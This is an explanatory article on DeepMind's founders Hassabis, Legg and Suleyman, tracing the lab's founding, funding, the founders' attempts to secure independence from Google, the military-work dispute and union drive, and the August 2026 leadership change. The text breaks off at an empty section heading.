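# DeepMind's three founders in 2026: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman

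## Who the three founders are and where each stood in September 2026

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company, in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer system able to do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Most AI at the time did one job, such as playing chess or translating text. Google bought the company in 2014. DeepMind became famous for a program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, and later for predicting the shapes of proteins. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models.

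Sixteen years after founding DeepMind, none of the three men runs the laboratory. Two still work for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the third heads the AI division of Microsoft, one of Alphabet's main rivals.

### Three posts in the autumn of 2026

Hassabis ran the lab until 5 August 2026. That day he told staff, in a message published in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that he was handing over his day-to-day operational responsibilities to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-serving DeepMind researcher, took over. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the change as part of a restructuring that followed delayed models and a string of prominent departures. Hassabis gave up the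 job that normally carries authority over budgets, staffing, training runs and releases, though as chair and chief scientist he can still persuade the people who make those decisions. He also leads Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug-design company he founded.

Legg's position has changed least. He was already chief scientist in 2019 (DeepMind, 2019), and his title is now chief AGI scientist. On 16 September 2026 he took on a more public job as managing editor of the new DeepMind Institute, which he leads with Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika, according to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026). The institute publishes essays and does not train models. The first batch included a case for keeping AI models' written reasoning readable so that people can check it for deception, a review of eleven economic policies for a world with AGI, and a proposal by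 Hassabis for testing the most advanced models. The institute tells readers that the essays are not Google's official view, and nothing Legg and Hassabis publish there binds the company.

Suleyman left DeepMind in 2019. He co-founded the start-up Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan in 2022, and became chief executive of Microsoft AI in March 2024 (*Demis Hassabis*, 2025). He is the only one of the three who still heads a large operating division, but it is easy to read too much into his title. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reported in August that Ali Farhadi leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team. Farhadi also set out the plan for the company to build its own frontier models and, in the long run, become self-sufficient in AI.

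Legg, at Google, and Suleyman, at Microsoft, spoke to the press about safety within days of each other that September, and they held similar views on the need for some restraint. Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that the time had come for the top labs to coordinate, which would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. Legg told the Financial Times that capabilities must not outrun safety controls, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival lab Anthropic, had just urged the industry to slow its releases of frontier models without pausing them, and Legg thought this "worth considering".

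| Founder | Background before 2010 | Part in the founding | Employer and title after August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chess prodigy, video-game designer and studio head, neuroscientist | Set the research approach, pitched to investors, led the company | Alphabet: chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet; also head of Isomorphic Labs |
| Shane Legg | AGI researcher from New Zealand, at University College London | Co-founder; brought an early concern with the danger of superintelligent machines | Google DeepMind: chief AGI scientist; also managing editor of the DeepMind Institute |
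| Mustafa Suleyman | Family friend of Hassabis with experience in policy | Co-founder; later led the applied work, including health | Microsoft: chief executive of Microsoft AI |

### The founding and the first money

Hassabis had been working towards such a company since his early twenties. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843, gives the fullest account of those years. Hassabis grew up in north London, was the second-best chess player in the world for his age at 13, and as a teenager programmed *Theme Park*, a game that sold 15 million copies. Charles Matthews, a Go master who mentored him at Cambridge, told Hodson that Hassabis at 20 already believed he needed certain things in place before he could work on AI at the level he wanted. In 1998 Hassabis started a games studio, Elixir, whose main project was an intricate political simulation.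 The game was scaled back before release and got lukewarm reviews, and he closed the studio in 2005. Matthews thinks Hassabis ran Elixir mainly to learn how to manage.

Hassabis still lacked knowledge of the brain, so he began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. There he showed that people with amnesia also struggle to imagine new experiences, which suggests a link between remembering and constructing mental images. According to Hodson, most of Hassabis's research was about how the brain acquires and retains concepts.

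He met Legg at the university's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. Legg was one of the few academics then using the term "artificial general intelligence" to describe their own plans. He also worried about what would happen if such plans succeeded. In 2009, a year before DeepMind was founded, he gave a lecture on the danger of superintelligent machines, which would far exceed human ability at most or all cognitive tasks.

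Suleyman was a family friend, not a scientist, and his experience was in policy. Years before Suleyman joined, Hassabis told him that the world needed grand simulations to understand its dynamics and solve its toughest social problems. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, writes that Hassabis recruited him with a pitch over a game of poker, according to a summary of the book on tianpan.co (2026). Accounts vary a little on how equal the three were. Hodson writes that Hassabis founded the company and the other two joined as co-founders, while Hassabis wrote in 2019 that he founded it "along with" them. Nobody disputes that Hassabis was the leader or that he went looking for money.

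That search took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. He spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with the investor Peter Thiel, who funded the event. He spoke there in August 2010. The DeepMind logo in the corner of his opening slide was the company's first public appearance, three months before its official founding on 15 November.

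DeepMind raised £2m, including £1.4m from Thiel. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese retrospective based on the biography and a documentary, reports that Thiel paid $2.3m, roughly the same sum in dollars, for nearly half the company.

The two accounts disagree about why Thiel invested. Hodson describes him as a more fervent believer in AGI than Hassabis, and cites a 2009 talk in which Thiel said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive. Huxiu says he didn't believe in AGI at all but liked bets that other investors rejected. In its account, when AI became fashionable after 2012 and DeepMind asked for more money, he hesitated, which disappointed Hassabis. The hesitation fits Huxiu's account better, since a believer should have grown keener as the evidence improved, but a higher price can put off a believer too.

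Thiel also led Hassabis to Elon Musk, who invested $5m. Musk was interested in safety. He thought AI would affect the future of human society and wanted it in responsible hands. According to Huxiu, Hassabis presented DeepMind to him as a new Manhattan Project, with himself as its Oppenheimer. In 2013 the company raised another $25m, including $13.6m from Solina Chau on behalf of the Hong Kong tycoon Li Ka-shing.

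That round was more than ten times the size of Thiel's cheque. The founders had given up nearly half their equity before they had anything to sell, and the research was getting more expensive each year. When Google bought the company in January 2014, for about $600m according to Hodson, the team was already used to depending on other people's money.

### What "solve intelligence" meant

DeepMind's mission statement was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis meant the second half literally. He told an interviewer that he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change, energy, genomics, macroeconomics and financial systems. The reasoning is that a scientist who works on one disease may cure it, but someone who builds a machine that can do science could, in principle, contribute to every cure. If such a machine is possible, building it should therefore come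 first.

The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that intelligence is one thing, which engineers can build once and apply in different fields. The second is that the great problems persist for lack of intelligence, and the third is that the machine will do what its makers intend. All three were open to doubt in 2010, and most of the later quarrels among the founders and their backers trace back to one of them.

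#### AGI in ordinary terms

Hodson defines artificial general intelligence as a hypothetical program that can perform intellectual tasks as well as a human, or better. The most important word is "general". A chess program may beat every person alive and still be unable to read a sentence. A general system would be able to play chess, read physics papers, plan an investment, hold a conversation, and learn an unfamiliar job without engineers rebuilding it.

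In the institute's launch essay of September 2026, Legg, Manyika and Hassabis defined AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities the human brain has. Under this definition, a system could do most paid office work and still fall short if it lacked some ability that nearly everyone has. The three wrote that current systems still fail at some basic tasks and added, "we expect those gaps to be closed soon." Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to say AGI had arrived. People who use a looser definition can conclude from the same models that it has, so a claim about how near AGI is means little without the speaker's definition.

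#### Why it looked eccentric

In 2010 machines could not reliably tell a cat from a dog, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026). The field was at a low point until a neural network's victory in the ImageNet image-recognition contest revived it in 2012. The few people working on AI were mostly in universities, and a company founded to build general AI had no product or customers, and it was unclear when it might have either.

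The other talks at the 2010 summit didn't help AGI's reputation. They had titles such as "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies", and Huxiu likens the gatherings to meetings of religious believers. Hassabis stalled on stage just before he said "AGI". His own talk had a drier title, "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", and its argument was technical.

Hassabis said researchers had tried two routes. Some wrote down by hand all the rules a thinking machine would need. This approach, known as symbolic AI, had been popular in the 1980s and 1990s but had disappointed, and Hassabis thought the mind was too subtle to describe that way. Others tried to copy the brain's physical wiring digitally, which he compared to examining a computer's transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works. He proposed to work at a level between the two, borrowing the brain's general methods of handling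 information without copying its cells or its particular rules. One such method was replay, in which, studies suggested, the sleeping brain runs through past experiences again and draws general principles from them.

Reinforcement learning came closest to this. A program starts with almost no information about its surroundings, such as a board game or a video game. It tries actions and receives a reward signal, such as a rising score. A neural network, made of layers of simple computing units that pick out patterns, adjusts itself to make the actions that led to reward more likely. The program repeats this many thousands of times.

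DeepMind's favourite demonstration was the Atari game *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out a wall of blocks. Without instruction, the program learned to send the ball behind the wall and let it clear the blocks from there. As Hodson points out, the demonstration didn't show that moving the bat even slightly higher on the screen would have made the program fail until it had gone through thousands more rounds of training. A child would hardly notice the change. The program had learned one game extremely well, but DeepMind still had to get from there to the general intelligence it had promised.

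Some researchers at DeepMind and Google, speaking anonymously to Hodson, doubted that learning from games would achieve DeepMind's 2010 aim. They argued that methods perfected in simulation might not work in the real world, which seldom supplies a score as games do. They were partly right. According to Huxiu's history, large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, overtook reinforcement learning, and OpenAI bet on them while Hassabis underrated them. Engineers later combined the two approaches, using reinforcement learning to tune language models on people's ratings of their answers. DeepMind kept that aim but no longer expected games and neuroscience to be enough to achieve it.

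#### Build it, apply it, keep it safe

The founding aim is to build general intelligence, apply it to science and society, and keep it safe. The mission statement covers only the first two parts. The 2026 launch essay covers all three in one line, where the directors call this a critical moment to build AGI safely and make sure that its benefits "far outweigh any risks".

Building AGI requires money for talent and computing power. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200m on staff and lost £282m, sums that only a very rich owner would tolerate for long. The work also became a race. When Google DeepMind was formed in 2023, Hassabis justified the merger by the need for "greater speed" and simpler decision-making. Mallaby's interviewers at Software Engineering Daily say Hassabis originally believed that AGI should be built safely and deliberately. A lab can try to be both fast and deliberate, but competitors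 may use the time it spends on extra testing to get ahead.

Hassabis and Suleyman favoured different uses of the technology from early on. Hassabis's examples came mostly from science, the best known being AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that outdid its competitors in 2018. Suleyman took the technology into hospitals and data centres. In 2016 he set up DeepMind Health to build Streams, an app that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse, and by the end of 2017 he had signed agreements with four large NHS hospitals. The British information commissioner found that one partner hospital had broken the law in handling patient data.

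Hodson raises a harder objection to the promise of solving everything else. A program needs a measure of success, and people do not agree on one for many of the problems on Hassabis's list. Success on climate change might mean a lower concentration of carbon dioxide, while an oil company measures success by its share price. More intelligence could find cheaper ways to cut emissions, which would be very valuable, but it would not by itself make the parties want the same thing. The objection is much weaker for protein structures, where experiments give the answer and everyone accepts it. This may be one reason DeepMind's clearest successes outside games came in science.

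The slogan doesn't mention safety, but Legg had lectured on it before the company existed, Musk had invested because of it, and the founders made it a term of the sale to Google. Safety covers at least two worries. The technical worry is that a very capable system might not do what its makers want. The launch essay of 2026 names "loss of control in future self-improving systems" alongside the nearer risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons. The political worry is about who gives orders to a system that does obey. An engineer might solve the technical problem completely without solving the political one. Musk's wish for responsible people to control AI was a political worry, and in 2010 those people were supposed to be the founders.

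### The main turns

- 2010: Hassabis presents DeepMind at the Singularity Summit in August and founds it officially with Legg and Suleyman on 15 November.
- 2014: Google buys DeepMind in January, its largest European acquisition up to then according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng*.
- 2019: Suleyman leaves DeepMind in December.
- 2022: Suleyman co-founds Inflection AI; in November OpenAI releases ChatGPT and catches Google unprepared.
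- 2023: Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain in April, with Hassabis as chief executive of the new Google DeepMind.
- 2024: Suleyman becomes chief executive of Microsoft AI in March; Hassabis shares the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
- 2026: Hassabis hands the running of Google DeepMind to Kavukcuoglu on 5 August; he, Legg and Manyika open the DeepMind Institute on 16 September.

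## How the founders tried to keep control of AGI inside Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Under company law, a parent company can normally tell a subsidiary what to build and what to do with the results. If DeepMind built AGI, Google's executives would therefore decide how to use it, unless the founders got them to agree to a different arrangement beforehand.

The founders spent about seven years trying, and asked for several different things that accounts of the dispute tend to lump together as "independence". Research autonomy is the freedom to choose problems, hire people and publish while someone else pays. An owner can grant it without signing anything and can end it just as easily. Legal independence is a protection that the owner can't remove alone, such as a contract over intellectual property or a company structure with no controlling shareholder. Outside oversight means that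 people who work for neither the lab nor its owner can see the lab's work and have the power to stop it. For most of its time under Google, DeepMind had plenty of research autonomy but little or none of the other two.

### The 2014 sale

Accounts differ on whether DeepMind had to sell. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash, and that Hassabis had sketched out a plan to fund its research by designing games. People familiar with the decision remember more pressure. They say the founders feared losing their independence but thought Google's money would keep the company alive and let them concentrate on science. Both accounts can be true, because DeepMind had enough cash to run the company in 2013 but far too little for the size it later reached. The $25m it raised that year would have covered about five weeks of its staff costs in 2017.

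Google confirmed the purchase on 27 January 2014 but has never disclosed the price. Reports at the time put it between $400m and $500m, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Hodson gives $600m, and people with knowledge of the deal have since said about $650m. These figures all come from unnamed sources, some of whom may have included the part of the founders' and early employees' compensation that depended on their staying for several years. Currency may have added to the confusion, since £400m, a figure common in the British press, was worth about $660m at the time. The higher estimates fit better with what is known of Hassabis's share. He held 21% of the company, which would be worth about $137m at a price of $650m, and Hodson valued his stock at around £100m.

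Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. DeepMind would stay in London and operate separately from Google, with access to Google's money and computers. Google also agreed to an ethics board and to a ban on using DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

The main legal protection was a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which Hodson revealed in 2019. Senior barristers in London drew it up, and DeepMind and Google signed it in the year before the sale. It barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. If DeepMind ever created AGI, a panel called the Ethics Board would control the core technology.

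Hodson's source, a person familiar with the transaction, thought this gave DeepMind solid legal backing. But somebody would have to decide when a system counted as AGI, which people define in different ways, and Google had a strong interest in that decision coming late. DeepMind kept the names of the panel's members secret, so outsiders could not judge whether they were independent or whether they ever met. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the panel. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, but said ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

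### Project Mario

The first meeting of DeepMind's oversight board, in August 2015, went badly. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, hosted it at the headquarters of SpaceX, his rocket company. By the end of the year he had helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor, and by most accounts the board never met again. It is unclear whether this board was the secret panel in Hodson's account. Several of OpenAI's first researchers had worked at DeepMind, and former colleagues say they copied some of DeepMind's plans, which OpenAI disputes.

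The founders had not solved a practical difficulty with outside oversight. Overseers need to know what a lab is working on, but the people best able to understand that work are often people who might want to build it themselves. Musk stayed worried about DeepMind after he left. In a 2016 email to OpenAI's leaders, he wrote that DeepMind wanted to build "one mind to rule the world".

The founders got another chance that same August, when Google announced a new parent company, Alphabet, which would own Google and a group of separate businesses with their own chief executives. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become one of these businesses. The plan to separate from Google, known inside DeepMind as Project Mario, then grew more ambitious than a move within Alphabet.

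The founders proposed a nine-member board with three people from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, either side would have needed the votes of two independents to win a majority. Alphabet, which was DeepMind's sole owner and paid for everything, would have held a minority of the seats, and much would have depended on who chose the independents.

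DeepMind's leaders considered several legal forms. The most modest was an ordinary Alphabet company, like the self-driving car business that became Waymo. This would have given DeepMind more distance from Google's product managers, but Alphabet would still have owned it and could have overruled it. A more radical option was a structure used by non-profits. In Britain this is typically a company limited by guarantee, which usually pays no dividends and has members instead of shareholders, so nobody can buy a controlling stake. The founders also discussed a "global interest company", a business with a duty to the world. This was their own label and not a category in British law, so they would have had to write the duty into the company's constitution and find someone able to enforce it.

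Alphabet's executives, including Ruth Porat, then the chief financial officer, opposed a spin-off. According to people familiar with the effort, they argued that AI was too strategic to let go and that DeepMind, unlike Waymo, had only one customer, Google. Waymo could expect to sell rides to the public and services to other companies, whereas Google would have been paying a separate DeepMind for technology that Google already owned.

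Hassabis kept trying, and at a retreat in Scotland in 2017 he and other leaders told staff that they planned to break away from Google. They had some reason for optimism because Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then chief executive of Alphabet, was sympathetic. Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. Hodson calls Page the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. But Page stepped down as chief executive in December 2019, and Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, took over Alphabet as well.

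The talks ended in April 2021. Parmy Olson broke the story in the Wall Street Journal, and *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* reports that Google rejected the request and that DeepMind told its staff late that month. The founders had suggested a non-profit structure, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on.

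### Testing the founders' argument

Project Mario makes sense if AGI is too important to leave to one company's profit motive, if a board can place binding limits on a company's owner, and if the owner will keep paying after losing control. The events of those years provide evidence about all three.

#### One company's profit motive

People who knew Hassabis say he believed that AI would be developed responsibly only if DeepMind was detached from Google's profit motive. Hodson found in 2019 that Google had not interfered much, and DeepMind could spend years on board games and proteins without producing a product. The pressure came later, when a competitor threatened Google's main business, and it led to a reorganisation of the whole lab. An owner's restraint when nothing is at stake is poor evidence of how it will behave with AGI, so the founders were probably right to want a guarantee early.

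It is less clear that the founders wanted to share control. Around 2019, over dinner in Silicon Valley, OpenAI's leaders proposed that if either lab got close to AGI, it should tell the other and then work with it so that neither cut corners on safety. Hassabis declined. He had decent reasons to distrust a rival's promise, and nobody had worked out how to check it. Still, some who know him say he wanted to proceed alone because he thought he was the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. An argument against control by any one company also applies to control by one lab. OpenAI's history suggests that legal form doesn't solve the problem either, since it began as a non-profit and became one of the main commercial competitors in the race to build AGI.

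#### A board that binds its owner

DeepMind's health work provides the best documented test of its attempts at independent oversight. Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology to oversee DeepMind Health, which handled sensitive patient records. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. According to several people familiar with the event, he thought the panel was more for show than for oversight, and Suleyman scoffed when he asked for the powers of a non-executive director. A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, thought its governance was more radical than Bracken gave it credit for, because members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

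Huppert had a point about openness, but the panel could not stop a decision by the owner. In November 2018 Google created its own health division, and five days later news came that DeepMind Health would be folded into Google's efforts. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services, and many people saw the move as a breach of that promise. DeepMind replied that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent and that Google could not use the data for other products. That was a real safeguard, but it came from the hospitals' contracts, and the panel had no contract to enforce.

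In 2019 Google set up an AI ethics board of its own, the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, to consider questions such as whether Google should help the military improve its drones. Staff objected to one member's views on gay and transgender people, another member resigned, and Google closed the council after about a week (ITPro, *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*).

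Both of these bodies were advisory, whereas the Review Agreement was a contract that a court could in principle have enforced. In practice, DeepMind would have had to sue its own parent, and a parent company can replace the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary before they sue. The nine-member board was an attempt to fix this weakness by changing who appointed the directors. But it needed Google's consent, and Google had no reason to give it, except perhaps the fear that the researchers would leave.

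Google's fear of losing DeepMind's staff to rivals was the founders' strongest source of leverage. According to Hodson, many employees felt more attached to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, which gave him considerable power over Google, DeepMind's sole shareholder, as long as they stayed loyal. Google preferred having them work for it indirectly to losing them to Facebook or Apple. This kind of leverage can protect research autonomy for a long time, but it depends on one man's standing with his staff, and nobody can enforce it once he changes his mind or changes jobs.

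#### Independence with the money still coming

DeepMind never found a large income of its own. Its plan to fund itself with games ended with the sale to Google. Streams, the hospital app, would have earned a performance-based fee, but the app moved to Google. DeepMind also tried to apply AI to financial trading. In 2015 it held talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, about a project called DeepTick, then carried on alone with more than 20 researchers and engineers. The system sometimes beat the market in simulations. Former employees say Hassabis was focused on other things, and the project fizzled out.

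DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies. It billed them £54m in 2017, about a fifth of that year's loss. According to British filings, its revenue over the five years to the end of 2024 was more than $7.8bn, all from within Alphabet, while its operating expenses were more than $9.6bn. The internal revenue shows that Google valued DeepMind's work, but Google also set the terms on which it bought that work.

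The weakest part of the founders' case was the idea that Google would pay for a lab it didn't control. A rich donor might do that, as governments do with universities, but a listed company's shareholders would ask what they were getting for billions of dollars a year. Google could have accepted guaranteed access to the technology in exchange, but the supply contract would then have brought back much of the profit motive. As AGI research became more expensive, it became harder to find anyone who would pay for it without wanting a say in it.

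### Suleyman leaves DeepMind

Suleyman, who had led the health division that Google absorbed, did not stay much longer. He went on leave in August 2019, and DeepMind said he was taking a break after ten hectic years. The Wall Street Journal later reported that employees had accused him of bullying staff, that DeepMind had brought in an outside lawyer to investigate, and that the company had taken away most of his management duties before the leave. Suleyman said he had accepted feedback that he drove people too hard and that his management style was sometimes not constructive, and he apologised to those affected.

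Hassabis (2019) announced Suleyman's departure in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* on 5 December, two days after Page stepped down at Alphabet. He praised Suleyman for helping to start the company and for the projects that cut energy use in Google's data centres and improved battery life on Android phones, but did not mention the leave or the complaints. He also credited Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Kavukcuoglu, his eventual successor, with leading much of DeepMind's work.

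Suleyman moved to Google as a vice-president working on AI products and policy, and left in January 2022. The complaints about his management are enough to explain his exit from DeepMind. Commentators sometimes attribute it to the fight over control, and the timing fits, since Google had taken over his division a year earlier and the talks about independence were still going on. But DeepMind was trying to separate from Google, so moving there was an odd choice for someone who left over independence. By the end of 2019, the founders' campaign had lost Page's protection and one of the three people who had negotiated the original terms.

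### The 2023 merger with Google Brain

Researchers at Google Brain, which was based mainly in the United States, helped invent the Transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. Google published the design in 2017 for anyone to use, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, Google could no longer maintain two large research groups that competed for the same computers and talent, so Pichai merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023.

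Google DeepMind describes the merged lab as "a single, focused team" under Hassabis. He gained operating control over Google's main AI research, including the group that had been DeepMind's internal rival, and far more influence over what Google built than he would have had as head of a small independent company. But DeepMind lost the separateness he had been defending since 2013. The 2014 terms were written for a lab that operated apart from Google's business, with its own technology and no duty to make products. After the merger, the lab's central task was to build Gemini, which Google uses in its search engine and sells to other companies.

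Hassabis took the job willingly and defended the merger in public, and colleagues say he made his commitment to product launches clear. He had failed to get a legal right to refuse Google's orders, so his next best option was to be the person Google turned to, which gave him influence only while he held the job. When he gave it up in August 2026, and Google did not appoint a new chief executive, three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was losing some of its independence and that power was shifting from London to California.

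The merger also made the 2014 condition banning military use of DeepMind's technology harder to apply, because it was no longer easy to tell which technology was DeepMind's. Once both groups were working on the same models, Google's cloud business was selling something that DeepMind's researchers had helped to make, and it was unclear whether the condition still applied to sales to armies. Google has not published its text. The condition may have lapsed, or Google's lawyers may read it narrowly.

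### The dispute over military work

For some years Google's general policy seemed to make the point irrelevant. In 2018 employees pushed the company to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI in drone operations. Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but not all work for armed forces. Google has since rebuilt its military business and competes with Amazon and Microsoft for defence cloud contracts, according to *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (Alliance News, 2026). One contract, Project Nimbus, supplies AI tools to Israel's military and to leading weapons manufacturers.

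Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika signed the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together, including on national security. Many people find that argument more convincing now than they would have in 2014, but it differs from the ban on military use that Hassabis had negotiated.

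In April 2026 Google announced a contract with the Pentagon for classified AI work. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) reports that by early May the Pentagon had agreements with seven AI companies that allowed "lawful use" of their systems. Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon over the use of its tools, was not among them. Under a lawful-use contract, the limits depend on the law and the government's interpretation of it, whereas the 2014 condition let the company set them.

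*Why I left Google DeepMind*, by a former employee, describes how a staff campaign against cloud sales to American immigration agencies became an attempt to stop Google from signing the deal. The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept terms without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the writer wanted ethics commitments that would "hold under pressure". The founders had wanted something similar from the Review Agreement, though the writer was seeking it as a rank-and-file employee. Hundreds of Google employees signed an open letter against the deal after it was made, but that failed too.

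Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, stopped working the day after the announcement by taking sick leave and holiday. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. She resigned in October and told Biddle (2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*) that she could not stay at a company helping to build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". She also published her employment contract, which barred staff for life from making negative statements about DeepMind. The company is now looking to amend that clause.

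Other employees turned to trade unions. On 5 May 2026, UK staff asked Google DeepMind to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. This would be the first union at a frontier AI lab, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). News outlets reported that staff had voted to unionise, but Google replied that no such vote had taken place. The reports referred to an internal ballot of CWU members at DeepMind, in which 98% of those voting were in favour, according to Middle East Eye. The result is good evidence of the members' views but tells us little about the rest of the staff.

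Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body. John Chadfield of the CWU said management had left the talks to its human resources staff, who treated them as a box-ticking exercise. Google DeepMind said it had listened to both supporters and opponents and acted in good faith. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles disputes over recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles are eligible, while Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) gives 1,200. The ballot had not taken place by 1 December.

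A win would oblige Google to negotiate, but the two sides disagree about what the talks should cover. The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on systems that let armies automate killing or governments conduct surveillance. DeepMind's lawyers say that staff can bargain only over pay, hours and holiday. British law largely supports the company's position, since compulsory recognition covers only those subjects unless the employer agrees to more. The employees' better hope is the leverage that once protected Hassabis, because researchers this good are hard to replace. According to Steinhorn, the lab's human resources team worries a great deal about losing them. Current employees also told her that the bad publicity from Liguori's campaign may have made management more cautious towards the organisers. Even if staff won a right to refuse, the Pentagon contract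 would remain in place and Google could give the work to someone else.

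## What changed at Google DeepMind in August 2026

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on Wednesday 5 August 2026. That job had been the source of his power inside Google since the 2023 merger that created the combined lab. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the lab's staff in a message that day. Hassabis sent his own message, and Google published the two together. Both men were trying to reassure people, so their cheerful tone is weak evidence, but their statements about roles and reporting lines are the firmest public record of who now decides what.

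### The two messages

Pichai explained the change by saying that Google had to move faster on its models and that he wanted Hassabis to give his full attention to the future of AGI. He wrote that Hassabis was already spending much of his time dealing with people outside the company, and that the two had long discussed a role that would suit this. Hassabis would keep Isomorphic Labs alongside his new posts as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet.

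Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, became its senior vice-president, and nobody became chief executive. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools. He also remained Google's chief AI architect.

Kavukcuoglu is little known outside the field. He was born in Turkey, studied in New York under the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, and joined DeepMind before Google bought it. He started its deep learning team and led the work on DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games, and on WaveNet, which generates speech. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes his own memo to staff, in which he said that his main concern was the clearest possible path to delivering the planned Gemini models and that the lab had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

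### Title, operating control and influence

An executive's job usually combines a title, operating control (authority over budgets, staffing, training and releases) and influence over whoever holds that authority. Hassabis had all three at Google DeepMind until August, when they were separated.

Hassabis's titles became grander, if anything, since Alphabet's chief scientist has a remit across the whole group. He gave up operating control of Google DeepMind but kept it at Isomorphic. His influence is harder to judge. Pichai promised that Hassabis would stay close to the lab's leaders and advise them on models and research, and Hassabis wrote that he would work with Pichai on global AGI matters. According to the Cyprus Mail, he will have a small number of direct collaborators.

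As far as the messages show, Hassabis's position as chair lets him only advise. The chair of an ordinary company presides over a board that can dismiss the chief executive, but neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned a board at Google DeepMind, a vote, or any right to stop a release. In Project Mario, the founders had asked for a board that could outvote Alphabet.

| Decision | Before 5 August 2026 | Since 5 August 2026 |
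|---|---|---|
| Development of the Gemini models | Kavukcuoglu led the work and reported to Hassabis | Kavukcuoglu leads the work and reports to Pichai; Hassabis advises |
| Frontier research | Hassabis, as head of the lab | Kavukcuoglu; Hassabis advises |
| The Gemini app and consumer strategy | Hassabis, who was passing more and more of it to Kavukcuoglu | Kavukcuoglu |
| The lab's budget, hiring and releases | Presumably Hassabis, under Pichai | Presumably Kavukcuoglu, under Pichai; neither message mentions them |
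| Alphabet's long-term approach to AGI | Hassabis and Pichai | Hassabis and Pichai; now a main part of Hassabis's job |
| Isomorphic Labs | Hassabis | Hassabis |

Leadership of the day-to-day work on Gemini changed less than the headlines suggested. Koray Kavukcuoglu's Google staff profile from before the reshuffle already credits him with leading the development of the lab's generative models and their integration into Google's products. The larger change was in the reporting line. In July, Hassabis could still overrule Kavukcuoglu in a disagreement about a model, but since August only Pichai can do so.

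### Late models and lost researchers

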